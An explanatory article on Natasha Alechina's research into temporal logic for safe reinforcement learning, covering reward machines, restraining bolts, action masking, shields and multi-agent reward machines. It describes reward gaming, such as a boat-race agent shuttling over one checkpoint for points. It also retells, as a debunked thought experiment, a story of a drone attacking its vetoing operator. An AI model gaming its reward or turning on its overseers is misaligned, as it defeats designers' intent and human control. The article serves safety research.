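# Natasha Alechina's work on temporal logic for safe and norm-following reinforcement learning

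## Why a logician works on learning agents

Natasha Alechina is a logician and computer scientist who studies how to make software agents follow rules. Much of her recent work concerns agents that learn by reinforcement learning instead of being programmed step by step. These agents try actions, receive numerical rewards and come to prefer the actions that earn more. The rules are formulas of temporal logic, a family of formal languages for describing the order of events in time. Reinforcement learning on its own does not take such rules as input, so the designer has to use the reward to express both what the agent should do and what it should avoid.

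Alechina took her first degree in logic at Moscow State University (Utrecht University, *Academic staff*) and studied for her doctorate in Amsterdam from 1991 to 1995. She was an associate professor at Nottingham until October 2019 and has been one at Utrecht University since November 2019. Since September 2023 she has also been professor of Safe and Responsible AI at the Open University of the Netherlands (Institute for Logic, Language and Computation, Amsterdam, alumni entry *Natasha Alechina*). Mehdi Dastani of Utrecht and Brian Logan of Aberdeen and Utrecht have written with her for more than a decade, and Giovanni Varricchione, Giuseppe De Giacomo and Giuseppe Perelli joined them for some of the work on learning. Before the work on learning, the group studied systems of several agents running hand-written programs, and the norms, or standards of behaviour, that such systems should uphold.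 In *Practical Run-Time Norm Enforcement with Bounded Lookahead*, Alechina, Bulling and colleagues (2015) asked when a monitor that sees only a few steps ahead can still prevent a violation. In *Norm Specification and Verification in Multi-Agent Systems*, Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2018) surveyed the languages for writing norms and the methods for checking by computer whether a system obeys them.

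A learning agent has no hand-written program to check. Before Alechina's inaugural lecture in November 2024, the Dutch trade publication Computable reported her view that we do not know what learning-based systems have learned. She proposed combining machine learning with symbolic methods, which people can verify.

### Rewards and what they cannot see

The standard model of a learning problem is the Markov decision process, or MDP. In *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning and Temporal Logic*, the first lecture of their 2026 course, Alechina and Logan define it as a tuple ⟨S, s₀, A, p, r, γ⟩. For a robot that serves drinks at a party, S is the set of possible states (where the robot stands, what it carries), s₀ is the state it starts in, and A is the set of actions, such as moving, grasping and delivering. The function p gives the probability of each next state after an action, and r gives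 a numerical reward for each transition between states. The discount factor γ is above 0 and at most 1, and values below 1 make later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that comes ten steps later is worth about 3.5.

A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value in a state s is the discounted reward that the agent can expect from there on:

v_π(s) = E[ r_{t+1} + γ r_{t+2} + γ² r_{t+3} + … | S_t = s ]

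An optimal policy maximises this value at s₀. The agent does not know p or r at first and has to discover both by acting. Q-learning, the algorithm Alechina and Logan use as an example, keeps an estimate of each action's value in each state. After each step, it moves the estimate for the action just taken towards the reward received plus the discounted value of the best next action. In its simplest form, with one table entry per state and action, it reaches an optimal policy given enough time.

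The reward in this model depends on the current state, the action and the next state. A requirement that can be checked from these three, such as "do not bump into the table", is Markovian. "Serve each guest only one drink" is non-Markovian if the robot's state includes its position and load but not who has already had a drink, because whether the robot has met the requirement then depends on the history. Handing Anna a drink is right the first time and wrong the second, but the state, the action and the next state are the same both times, so r has to return the same number. The designer could add a record of past deliveries to the state by hand, which is easy for one guest. For ten guests, the record has to distinguish 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations of who has been served, and the next requirement will need its own record.

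### The case against tuning rewards by hand

Even where history does not matter, rewards are only proxies for what the designer wants. Alechina and Logan (2025) start from this point in their tutorial *Reward Machines and Norms*, and they repeat and extend the argument in the 2026 course. They call it reward gaming when an agent exploits a loophole in the reward to collect more than the designer intended. They described writing an error-free reward function for any reasonably complex real-world task as "nearly impossible" in 2025 and "difficult" in 2026.

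Their main example is a boat race from *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of small test environments by Jan Leike and colleagues. The boat earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the direction of the arrow, and loses a little for moving the wrong way round. The designer wants the boat to complete laps, but the agent learns to shuttle back and forth over one arrow, because each re-entry earns 3 points and going back loses fewer than that. Rewarding only a finished task would remove the gain from shuttling, but the agent would then get no signal until it happened to complete the task by accident, which can take a very large number of trials or never occur. The agent may also still learn something the designer did not want, and Alechina and Logan add that nobody may notice until an unexpected event reveals it.

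A second example in both sets of slides needs correcting. The slides describe a military drone that learned in simulation to kill the operator who kept vetoing its strikes and, after its designers penalised that, destroyed the communication tower instead. The simulation never took place. Navy Times' *Air Force official's musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* (2023) quotes a US Air Force spokesperson calling it "a hypothetical thought experiment, not a simulation". The colonel who had told the story conceded that he "mis-spoke", according to Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*. The slides cite the Guardian of 2 June 2023, and Al Arabiya English's *US Air Force denies reports of AI-controlled drone simulation that ‘killed’ operator* (2023) shows that the Guardian carried the denial that same day. The story still works as a parable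 about patching rewards one at a time, but it is not evidence of what a trained agent has done, and the boat race is enough to support the point.

Alechina and Logan object most to designers repeatedly modifying the reward until the agent seems to do the right thing. They call this "reward hacking", though most of the field uses that phrase for an agent exploiting flaws in its reward. Good behaviour in the situations the designer observed does not establish that the policy is correct in others. They argue that in safety-critical uses, regulators and the public must be convinced that the controlling program is safe, and that the ideal is a proof, under stated assumptions, that learning will end in correct behaviour.

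The 2026 course also raises the problem of safety during learning. A learner tries all its actions, including unsafe ones. This is harmless in a simulator, but an agent that learns in the real world, or never stops learning, can do damage long before its policy settles, and a proof about the final policy does not prevent this.

Their alternative is to specify the desired behaviour in a logical language and generate the rewards or safety constraints from that specification. They claim that such declarative specifications describe behaviour more precisely and modularly, make reward gaming less of a problem, speed up learning through structured feedback, and can provide formal safety guarantees even during learning. Generating rewards from a formula does not provide the last benefit, because a guarantee during learning requires a mechanism that stops actions. *Specification-Guided Reinforcement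 Learning* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) likewise describes reward design as tedious and error-prone, but it also points to fundamental limits on learning from specifications that cover an unbounded future.

### From a formula to a reward

The language in question is linear temporal logic (LTL), whose formulas are true or false of a whole sequence of states. To the usual "and", "or" and "not" it adds X (in the next state), G (in every state from now on), F (in some state, now or later) and U (until). A cut-down version of an errand from the course is

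F(coffee ∧ F office)

or, read aloud, "at some point the agent gets coffee, and then or later it is at the office". One of the four clauses that Alechina and Logan write for the boat race is

G(up → X(¬up U right))

"Whenever the boat crosses the upward arrow, from the next step on it does not cross that arrow again until it has crossed the rightward one." A boat that shuttles back and forth over a single arrow immediately violates this rule. Standard LTL describes infinite sequences, while a variant called LTLf describes finite ones, which suits tasks that end.

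A reward machine turns such a formula into numbers. It is a finite automaton, a device with a fixed set of internal states, that reads events and outputs rewards. Alechina and Logan, in *Lecture 2*, of the course, take over the definition of Rodrigo Toro Icarte and colleagues: a tuple (U, u_I, F, Σ, δ, r), where U is the set of machine states, u_I the initial one, F a set of terminal states (no relation to the operator F) and Σ the set of events. The function δ gives the next machine state for each state and event, and r gives the reward. A separate labelling function L looks at each step in the environment and reports which events occurred. For the coffee errand the machine is small:

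| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀: no coffee yet | agent picks up coffee | u₁ | 0 |
| u₀: no coffee yet | anything else | u₀ | 0 |
| u₁: coffee collected | agent reaches the office | u₂ (terminal) | 1 |
| u₁: coffee collected | anything else | u₁ | 0 |

If an agent sees only its position, stepping into the office gives a reward of 1 on some occasions and 0 on others, and nothing in the agent's state explains the difference. The agent also has to act the same way whenever it is in a given corridor, whether it should be heading for the coffee machine or the office. If the agent instead sees the pair (s, u), its position and the machine's state, stepping into the office always gives a reward of 1 from (corridor, u₁) and 0 from (corridor, u₀). The next machine state, δ(u, L(s, a, s′)), also depends only on the current pair and the step just taken.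 Rewards and transitions are therefore Markovian again over the enlarged state set S × U, and any standard algorithm applies. The agent can now go left in the corridor when the machine is in u₀ and right when it is in u₁.

The enlarged state set does not have to slow learning in proportion to its size. After each real step, an algorithm can also work out what reward the same step would have earned in every other machine state, and learn from those hypothetical cases. Alechina and Logan, citing experiments by Toro Icarte and colleagues, report that this can considerably reduce the number of steps needed on tasks with many parts, while plain Q-learning over the pairs is often enough for simple tasks.

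If the formula is in LTLf and the machine gives a reward only for completing the task, any optimal policy satisfies the formula, provided that this is possible. The guarantee covers only optimal policies, so it does not apply to an agent halfway through training. In the worst case, the size of the machine is doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

### A bolt that does not hold anything shut

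De Giacomo had already used the same technique, a visible automaton state, for a slightly different purpose. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018; in print 2019) takes its name from the device that owners in *Star Wars* attach to a droid to limit what it does. In the paper, the bolt is a rule-giver that has little information about the agent it restrains. The agent and the bolt observe different features of the same world. In the party example, the robot senses its own pose and where people and objects are, while the bolt senses who each guest is, how old they are and what they have received. The bolt's rule is to serve everyone exactly one drink and one snack, and no alcohol to minors.

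The bolt is a list of pairs (φᵢ, rᵢ), each a temporal formula with a reward for satisfying it. It converts every formula into an automaton and sends the agent the extra rewards and the current states of the automata, but not the guests' ages or identities. The main theorem is that the agent can learn an optimal policy from its own features plus the automaton states. The proof requires that, once the agent knows these, the hidden facts carry no further information about what happens next. This condition fails if the guests change places and the robot cannot tell them apart, because whether the next glass is somebody's second depends on which guest receives it.

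In the experiments, the bolt steered learning. One bolt required an agent playing the video game Breakout to clear the columns of bricks from left to right. Two agents, one of which could also shoot, learned to comply using different policies. Training took five minutes for the agent that could shoot and an hour for the other, on walls of slightly different size. De Giacomo and colleagues chose each time limit so that training would always find a compliant policy. The results therefore show that the method can work, but don't measure how often it fails. The agents were also trained in simulation, where violations during training did no harm.

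In *Pure Past Action Masking*, a talk at the Open University, Alechina (2023) described a restraining bolt as an automaton "intercepting unsafe actions". The bolt of De Giacomo and colleagues rewards compliance rather than intercepting actions, and the agent complies if the reward is large enough. Suppose pouring a second drink earns the robot an immediate reward of 1, while the bolt gives 10 for a compliant evening, a hundred steps later. At γ = 0.999, the value in the experiments, the later reward is still worth about 9, so the robot does better to comply. At γ = 0.95 it is worth about 0.06, and the robot does better to pour. De Giacomo and colleagues note that scaling the bolt's rewards requires knowing the rough size of the agent's own, and leave the choice of scale outside their paper. A reward machine can attach a reward of minus infinity to a violation, which no gain can outweigh,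 but the agent finds out about that penalty by incurring it.

The literature on norms had long separated these two ways of enforcing a rule. Alechina, Dastani and Logan call the first regimentation, where the system makes the violating action impossible or undoes its effects. The second is sanctioning, where the agent can violate the norm and the system responds afterwards, for instance with a fine. Regimentation takes away much of the agent's autonomy, while sanctions work only if the system can observe the violation. An action mask is a form of regimentation because it removes forbidden actions before the agent chooses. Reward machines and restraining bolts work through incentives, as sanctions do.

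Blocking also has limits, which the 2015 paper worked out for guards, functions from the history so far to the set of permitted next states. Alechina and colleagues proved that a guard with enough lookahead can enforce any safety norm ("this never happens") perfectly, ruling out every violation and nothing else. They also showed that guards cannot, in general, perfectly enforce norms of the form "this happens eventually". However long an agent has put off its duty, it could still perform it at the next step, so a guard must either allow endless delay or impose a deadline that the norm does not contain. For example, a guard can prevent the party robot from making a second delivery to Anna without blocking anything the norm permits, but it can ensure the first delivery only by adding a deadline. The 2015 guards also required a complete finite model of everything the system could do, which a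 reinforcement learner lacks at the start. Shields, the best-known filters for learning agents, still need an abstract version of that model. Alechina and her co-authors later proposed masks, which instead attach to each action a condition on the past.

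## Masking actions according to the past

The mask allows the agent to hand Anna a drink only if she has not had one before. This condition concerns only the past, so a logic for expressing such conditions needs no operators about the future. In *Pure-Past Action Masking* (PPAM, 2024), Alechina and five co-authors, including Varricchione and De Giacomo, use pure-past linear temporal logic (PPLTL) to express them. Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues had outlined the method a year earlier in *Preemptive Restraining Bolts*. Unlike De Giacomo's original restraining bolt, the preemptive one acts before the agent chooses an action and does not change the rewards.

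### A logic that looks backwards

PPLTL starts from fluents, basic propositions whose truth can change over time, such as "the valve is open". It builds formulas by the rule

φ ::= p | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | Yφ | φ since φ

where p is any fluent. Yφ ("yesterday φ") is true if φ was true one step earlier, and is false at the very first step. The formula φ₁ since φ₂ is true if φ₂ was true at some step, possibly the present one, and φ₁ has been true at every step after that. Two abbreviations are useful. Oφ ("once φ") stands for "true since φ" and means that φ is true now or was true at some earlier step. Hφ ("historically φ") means that φ has been true at every step so far.

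De Giacomo, Di Stasio and colleagues, who reviewed the logic in *Pure-Past Linear Temporal and Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (2020), give the example "every time you took the bus, you bought a new ticket beforehand":

H(bus → Y(¬bus since ticket))

The step before every bus ride must satisfy "no ride since the last ticket". The same rule in LTLf, which looks forwards, takes a noticeably longer formula.

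A mask has to evaluate such formulas at every step, and the history keeps getting longer. It does not need to store that history, because "since" obeys the equivalence

φ₁ since φ₂ ≡ φ₂ ∨ (φ₁ ∧ Y(φ₁ since φ₂))

Suppose a passenger buys a ticket at step 1, waits at step 2 and rides at step 3. "¬bus since ticket" is true at steps 1 and 2. Its value at step 3 depends only on its value at step 2 and the events of step 3. The passenger rides without buying a new ticket, so it becomes false. The value of a Y formula depends only on the previous value of the formula Y applies to, and everything else depends on the present. One stored bit per subformula is therefore enough to evaluate a formula, however long the history. Varricchione and colleagues prove this by induction on the structure of the formula.

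### What the agent can still learn

A PPAM mask consists of a set of fluents and one PPLTL formula φₐ for each action a. The agent may take action a only when φₐ is true of the history so far. The fluents need not be features that the agent uses for its own task.

Alechina and her co-authors turn this into an ordinary learning problem by building a product MDP. Its states are pairs (s, v), where s is a state of the original MDP and v lists the truth values of all subformulas of the mask. An action is available in (s, v) if it is possible in s and its formula is true in v. Rewards are unchanged. After each step, the environment supplies a new s and new fluents, which together with the old v determine the new v.

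Theorem 1 states that an agent can find an optimal policy for the masked problem by learning in this product. The mask permits the same actions after every history that ends in the same pair (s, v), because v contains the truth value of every φₐ. The rewards and the probabilities of what follows each action are also the same. The best policy based only on the current pair therefore yields at least as much reward as any policy based on the whole history, and a standard algorithm can learn it.

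"Optimal" here means best among the policies that the mask permits. If the designer's formulas forbid more than safety requires, the agent may lose reward, and the theorem gives no bound on how much. The theorem assumes that at least one action is available after every possible history. It also assumes that the agent's state and the mask's fluents together determine the probabilities of what happens next, much as with the original bolt. If this second assumption fails, the agent may miss the best permitted policy, but the mask still blocks every action whose formula is false.

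A mask with k subformulas adds k true-or-false features to each state and can multiply the number of states by up to 2ᵏ. The increase is usually smaller because the truth of one subformula often determines that of another. A learner that keeps a table entry for every state may need up to 2ᵏ times as many entries, while a neural network that takes the features as inputs needs k more inputs.

### The water tank

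*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), by Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues, introduced shields and the example that later work uses for testing. An agent learns to run a hot-water tank using little energy. The tank holds 100 litres, and the level must stay above 0 and below 100 (1 to 99 in whole litres). Each second, between 0 and 1 litre flows out, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in if the inlet valve is open. To limit wear on the valve, the agent must keep each setting for at least three seconds. Every second it chooses "open" or "close", and choosing "open" when the valve is already open changes nothing.

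The worst case for opening is an inflow of 2 litres and no outflow. Over the three compulsory seconds the level then rises by 6, so the agent may open the valve at 93 litres (93 + 6 = 99) but not at 94. The worst case for closing is an outflow of 1 litre a second, which lowers the level by 3, so the agent may close the valve at 4 litres but not at 3. The mask in the 2024 paper combines these thresholds with the three-second rule:

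φ_open = level ≤ 93 ∧ (closed → Y closed ∧ YY closed)

φ_close = level ≥ 4 ∧ (open → Y open ∧ YY open)

The same pair appears in the 2023 paper and in the slides of Alechina's talk that year. Alechina and her co-authors' AAAI conference poster repeats the formula for opening.

The printed formulas break the assumption about available actions, although none of these texts contains the calculation that shows this. If the valve has been shut for three seconds, the level is 93, and the agent opens the valve, then in the worst case the level is 95 a second later. Now φ_open is false because 95 is more than 93, and φ_close is false because the valve was still closed a second ago. The agent may neither leave the valve open nor shut it. The same can happen after opening at any level from 90 to 93, and after closing at 4 or 5. A third action, "do nothing", would give the agent a permitted action in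 these cases, but without a condition of its own it would let an open valve overflow the tank.

The trouble is that "open" covers both switching the valve and leaving it as it is, while the thresholds 93 and 4 are right only for switching. A setting less than three seconds old simply has to continue. After that, leaving the valve open for one more second adds at most 2 litres, which is safe up to 97, and leaving it closed removes at most 1, which is safe down to 2. A repaired mask is then:

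| Valve now | Time in this setting | "Open" permitted | "Close" permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | under 3 seconds | no | yes |
| Closed | 3 seconds or more | if level ≤ 93 | if level ≥ 2 |
| Open | under 3 seconds | yes | no |
| Open | 3 seconds or more | if level ≤ 97 | if level ≥ 4 |

PPLTL can express every row, and every row leaves at least one action available. The level stays between 1 and 99 as long as the tank does not start almost full or almost empty. The slip does not affect Theorem 1, which assumes that an action is available, and the code published with the paper may treat the case differently from the printed formulas. Still, experts in the logic made this slip in a small example with two actions.

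### How a shield finds the thresholds

Shielding would have computed these numbers automatically. The designer writes a rule about the behaviour of the whole system, such as "the level is always below 100", in Safety LTL, a fragment of LTL for requiring that something bad never happens. The designer also supplies an abstract model of the environment, reduced to what matters for safety. An algorithm translates the rule into an automaton and combines it with the model into a game, in which the agent picks actions and the environment picks the worst outcome the model allows.

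Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe how to solve the game backwards. The algorithm first marks the states that violate the rule. It then marks each state from which the environment can force a move into a marked state whatever the agent does, and repeats this until nothing changes. The unmarked states form the winning region, and the shield permits exactly the actions that are sure to stay inside it. In the tank, 100 litres is a violation. If the valve is open with one compulsory second left, the state is marked at 98 litres, and with two seconds left it is marked at 96. Opening the valve at 94 can lead to 96, so the shield blocks it. Opening at 93 leads to 95 at worst, so the shield permits it. The repaired table permits the same actions as this calculation.

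Solving the game takes time linear in its size. Alshiekh and colleagues obtained a shield for the tank in less than a second. Their agents reached an optimal policy both with and without a shield, but much sooner with one.

A PPAM mask does not take an environment model as input, which Alechina and her co-authors count as an advantage where a model is hard to build. The designer has to write the condition for each action instead. For "serve nobody twice", the condition is little more than the rule itself. For the tank, the designer needs the flow rates to work out the figure of 93, and so still relies on a model of the environment, but no algorithm checks the reasoning. The 2024 paper therefore recommends masks where safety rules correspond directly to actions, and shields where a rule constrains how the system may develop later.

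Könighofer and colleagues stress that a shield's guarantee is relative to the model. If the model omits something relevant to safety, the shield cannot protect against it. If no safe action exists, the designer cannot build a shield and has to relax the requirement.

Recent work on shields addresses the drawbacks that masks were meant to avoid. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) say that shields see limited use because the models they require take expertise and engineering effort. They extended their synthesis tool Tempest to work with ordinary learning software and supplied ready-made models for Minigrid, a family of small grid worlds. The tutorial *Formal Methods for Safe Reinforcement Learning* by Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026) includes a part on shielding without prior knowledge. Another drawback is that people find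 it hard to see why a computed shield forbids an action. In *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Rieder, Pranger and colleagues (2025) generate decision trees that explain which actions the shield allows and why it rules out others. The trees are several orders of magnitude smaller than the shield. With a mask, the formula that somebody wrote for a blocked action explains why it is blocked.

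### Equal power, unequal length

According to Theorem 2 of the 2024 paper, for every shield there is a PPAM mask that enforces the same safety property. The proof uses a result from Lenore Zuck's 1986 doctoral thesis that, for each state of an automaton built from a Safety LTL formula, some PPLTL formula describes exactly the histories that lead to that state. The mask's condition for an action then joins with "or" all the situations in which the shield would permit that action. These situations include the current state of the shield's environment model, which the proof adds to the mask's fluents. The two methods are therefore equally expressive when the mask has the same information as the shield, including the environment model.

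Theorem 2 guarantees that some mask matches the shield, but not that a particular handwritten mask does. Alechina and her co-authors leave out their water-tank results because, by this theorem, the masked and shielded agents "learn exactly the same policies". That does not follow for the printed formulas, since a shield would let the valve stay open at 95 litres.

Theorem 2 also doesn't limit how long the mask's formulas become, which matters when comparing the resources that masks and shields need. According to the 2024 paper, the size of a shield is double exponential in its specification, up to about 2 to the power 2ⁿ for a Safety LTL formula of length n. The 2023 paper had given it as single exponential. A mask with formulas of total length m multiplies the number of states by at most about 2ᵐ. In a summary for a Dutch-Belgian conference, Alechina and her co-authors call this "an exponential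 improvement". That is true if m is close to n, but not if the past formulas have to be exponentially longer than the future one, because 2ᵐ is then also double exponential in n.

In *Succinctness issues for LTLf and safety and cosafety fragments of LTL*, Artale, Geatti and colleagues (2024) prove that, for finite sequences, some properties need exponentially longer formulas in LTLf than in pure-past logic, while others need exponentially longer formulas in pure-past logic. For the safety rules that shields use, they show that a past formula under a single "always" can be exponentially shorter than any equivalent in Safety LTL. When they wrote, it was not known whether a Safety LTL formula could also be exponentially shorter than any equivalent past formula of this kind. The best known general translation from LTLf into pure-past logic can lengthen a formula triple-exponentially, so De Giacomo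 and colleagues advise writing properties in the past logic from the start. Alechina conceded in her 2023 talk that corresponding formulas "can be very large".

The past logic has a computational advantage. For formulas of equal length, the automaton is at most single exponential in size for PPLTL but can be double exponential for LTLf. *LTLf+ and PPLTL+* (2024) points out that it is odd for computing a strategy to be exponentially easier with PPLTL, since the two logics express the same properties and neither is always more concise. A designer whose rule is naturally about the past gets this advantage, but one who translates a future formula into PPLTL may lose it because the translation can make the formula longer.

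### Two experiments

The first experiment in the 2024 paper repeats De Giacomo's cocktail party on a 5 by 5 grid with four guests. The mask restricts only the action "serve". The robot can serve a drink only when it is beside a guest who has not had one, and it cannot serve alcohol to a minor. The rule for snacks is similar. Like the guards of 2015, the mask can prevent a second delivery but cannot make the robot carry out the first, which depends on the agent's own reward.

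Alechina and her co-authors trained one agent with the mask and another with the original restraining bolt, using the same learning algorithm and settings. Each did 10 runs of 4,000 iterations, with at most 1,000 steps per iteration. The agent with the bolt broke the rules a median of 164.5 times, or about once every 24 iterations if that is a count per run. The masked agent never broke them, which the construction guarantees as long as the program evaluates the formulas correctly. It also earned more and learned to complete all the deliveries sooner, which is the more informative result. This is probably because it had fewer actions to try, an explanation that Alechina and her co-authors take from earlier work on masking.

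The second experiment uses the boat race, in which an agent can collect reward by shuttling over one checkpoint. Here the mask restricts movement. The condition for moving west is

φ_west = ¬(north ∨ west) since (south ∨ east)

where each fluent is true when the boat moves onto that checkpoint. In words, the last checkpoint was the southern or the eastern one. The other three directions have analogous conditions. After the northern checkpoint, for instance, the boat may go only east or south, so it cannot turn back.

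Over 10 runs of 200,000 steps, the masked agent learned to complete laps as well as the environment allows. The score is the number of clockwise moves minus the number of anticlockwise moves, up to a maximum of 100. The unmasked agent learned to move back and forth and scored 0. A stronger algorithm does not fix the problem by itself, since Leike and colleagues had already tried two deep-learning methods in the same environment without success.

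These formulas have a gap like the one in the water tank example. Before the boat reaches its first checkpoint, all four are false and no move is available. The masked agent did sail, so the program must handle the start in some way the formulas leave out.

The result shows that a mask can close a loophole its designer knows about. Leike and colleagues built the boat race to demonstrate this loophole, and the mask specifies the correct direction of travel at every point of the course. A designer who had not foreseen the shuttling would have had no reason to write those conditions.

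### Faulty sensors, continuous actions and several agents

The guarantee also requires the mask to have the right fluents, and an error can persist in PPLTL's compact memory. If a camera misses Anna's first drink, the bit for "once served" stays false and the mask permits another. If it registers a drink she never got, the bit stays true and she gets nothing all evening. In the tank, a misread valve position stops affecting the mask after two more readings, because the formulas reach back only two steps. Alechina and her co-authors leave fluents that the mask cannot fully observe to future work and suggest methods for evaluating temporal formulas on incomplete histories. For shields, Könighofer and colleagues recommend probabilistic models when sensors occasionally fail, which partly solves the problem. A shield that uses such a model permits an action if the risk of a violation, often within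 a fixed number of steps, stays below a threshold.

Writing one formula per action also requires a finite list of actions. A robot arm that can apply any force within a range has no such list, and the 2024 paper lists continuous actions as another open problem. Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2025) study shields for continuous states and actions in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*.

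Luchi (2025) carries out the planned extension to several agents in *Pure Past Action Masking for Safe Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a master's thesis that Alechina supervised at Utrecht. The formulas of a central mask define which joint actions are safe. An algorithm then splits this mask into one per agent, so that the agents can act without communicating. Luchi proves that the individual masks keep the central mask's safety guarantee and tests them in experiments.

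Agents can lose some freedom when they don't communicate. Suppose two robots stand beside Anna, each with a drink. The central mask only has to stop them from both serving her at once. If neither robot can tell what the other is about to do, at least one robot's individual mask has to forbid it from serving at that moment, even if the other robot then stays idle.

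## Building reward machines from a description of the task

A mask can stop two robots from serving Anna at the same moment, but the robots have to learn from rewards how to divide the work. Learning from rewards is harder when several agents learn at once. Suppose one robot has learned to carry drinks because the other carries snacks. If the other robot switches to drinks, the first robot's best policy changes, even though the guests and the room are the same. Researchers call this problem non-stationarity.

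A designer could avoid this problem by training the team as a single agent, but the number of joint states and actions grows exponentially with the size of the team. For three agents on a 10 by 10 grid, a policy for the whole team takes about two billion stored values, according to Neary, Xu and colleagues (2021) in *Reward Machines for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They proposed writing one reward machine for the team and splitting it into a smaller machine for each agent, which keeps only the events the agent can observe. Each agent then trains alone with its own machine. In one test, ten agents had to meet at one place and then go to separate goals. Agents with their own machines soon succeeded, while agents trained with two standard methods had still not succeeded when training ended.

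In Neary and colleagues' approach, the designer had to write the team machine and then check that the individual machines, running side by side, were equivalent to it. *Synthesising Reward Machines for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues, 2023) showed how to compute all these machines from a description of the goal. The journal version with the same title (Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues, 2026) adds full proofs and larger experiments.

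### Finding a strategy for the team

The running example is CooperativeButtons, a 10 by 10 grid with three agents, three buttons and coloured walls. Agent 1 has to reach a cell called Goal. It first presses the yellow button, which lowers the wall in front of agent 2. Agent 2 presses the green button, which frees agent 3. Agents 2 and 3 then have to stand on the red button together, which lowers the last wall between agent 1 and Goal. Moves can go wrong: with probability 0.2, an agent ends up in a cell next to the one it was aiming for. (Neary and colleagues, whose set-up the later experiments reuse, give this probability as 2%.)

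The designer describes this environment in an abstract model that leaves out positions and walking. The model has five states, one for each stage of the task, and actions such as "press yellow", "go to Goal" and "do nothing". It also lists what each agent can observe: Goal and the yellow and red buttons for agent 1, all three buttons for agent 2, and the green and red buttons for agent 3.

The goal is a formula of alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), which describes what groups of agents can bring about. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ means that the agents in A have a strategy that makes φ true, whatever the other agents do. If Agt is the set of all agents, the goal is

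⟨⟨Agt⟩⟩ F Goal

or, in words, "together, the agents can make sure that agent 1 eventually reaches Goal".

A strategy is useful only if the agents can carry it out based on what they observe. In *MARL with Reward Machines*, the third lecture of their course, Alechina and Logan illustrate this with two robots that push a carriage round a track from opposite sides. The carriage can be at position 0, 1 or 2, and robot 1 wants to keep it away from position 1. Robot 1 should wait when the carriage is at 0 and push when it is at 2, but it cannot tell these two positions apart. The method therefore considers only uniform strategies, in which an agent takes the same action in all states that look the same to it.

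A model checker, a program that tests whether a formula is true in a model, searches for such a strategy. Varricchione and colleagues use one called MCMAS, which tries uniform strategies one after another until one achieves the goal. In the buttons model, agents 1 and 2 each have two states in which they can either act or do nothing, and agent 3 has one. That makes 2⁵, or 32, joint strategies, and the only one that works is for every agent to act whenever it can. The number of joint strategies grows quickly with team size. Twenty-five agents with two such states each have about 10¹⁵.

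The method accepts only goals that apply to the whole team and contain a single temporal operator ("next", "always" or "until"). F Goal is allowed because it is short for "true until Goal". A designer can require the agents to break nothing until they reach Goal, but not to keep returning to Goal, because that would nest one temporal operator inside another.

### One machine for each agent

The strategy passes through the five abstract states in a fixed order. The team machine has the same five states and moves to the next one when it reads the effect of the right action, such as "yellow pressed". An individual machine merges the states that its agent cannot tell apart. In the table, states with the same letter in a column are merged.

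| What has happened | Next step | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Agent 1 presses yellow | a | a | a |
| Yellow pressed | Agent 2 presses green | b | b | a |
| Yellow and green pressed | Agents 2 and 3 press red | b | c | b |
| All three pressed | Agent 1 goes to Goal | c | d | c |
| All three pressed, agent 1 at Goal | none | d | d | c |

The machines for agents 1 and 2 have four states each, and the machine for agent 3 has three. Every machine also has an error state, which it enters if the agents break an invariant, a condition they must maintain. This brings the team machine to six states. The handwritten team machine has eight because it also tracks whether agents 2 and 3 are standing on the red button.

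The team machine outputs 1 when agent 1 reaches Goal and 0 otherwise. The journal version's formula for the individual machines needs a correction, because it attaches the reward to whatever the agent observes of the team's last action. Agents 2 and 3 do not observe agent 1's arrival, so the formula, taken literally, would give them 1 for any step in which they observe no event. Alechina and Logan instead attach the reward to entering the final state, as Neary and colleagues do. Agents 2 and 3 then earn 1 when they press the red button, which completes their part.

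Each agent trains alone and learns which moves on the grid bring about the next event in its machine. The training program simulates events that involve its teammates, letting each one occur with probability 0.3. For example, after agent 1 presses the yellow button, it waits for the red button to be pressed, and the program reports a press after a random delay.

### What the proofs cover

Theorem 1 of the journal version states that the individual machines together output the same reward as the team machine at every step, as long as the events follow the chosen strategy. The designer therefore no longer has to check that the machines are equivalent.

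Theorem 2 concerns the team's chance of success. For a goal with "next" or "until", let Vᵢ be the undiscounted reward that agent i can expect from its machine when the whole team acts together, and V the same for the team machine. Each machine outputs 1 at most once, so these values are probabilities of success, and

max{0, V₁ + … + Vₙ − (n − 1)} ≤ V ≤ min{V₁, …, Vₙ}

If three agents each complete their part with probability 0.9, the team succeeds with a probability between 0.7 and 0.9. With 25 agents at 0.95 each, the lower bound is 0, so the theorem no longer guarantees any minimum chance of success. For "always" goals, the team's probability of failure is at least the largest of the agents' individual failure probabilities and at most their sum.

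Varricchione and colleagues conclude that agents are equally likely to succeed whether they train individually or together. The theorem does not show this, because it compares rewards for policies that the team carries out together, and an agent that succeeds alone with simulated teammates may do worse with real ones. For example, two agents could block each other in a corridor that each had to itself during training. Neary and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that each agent moves independently of the others. The journal version defines an agent's solo environment by averaging over what the others might be doing, which would hide the blocked corridor. The 2023 version also notes that individually optimal policies make an optimal team policy when the discount factor γ is 1, but not necessarily when it is smaller, and the experiments use 0.9 and 0.99.

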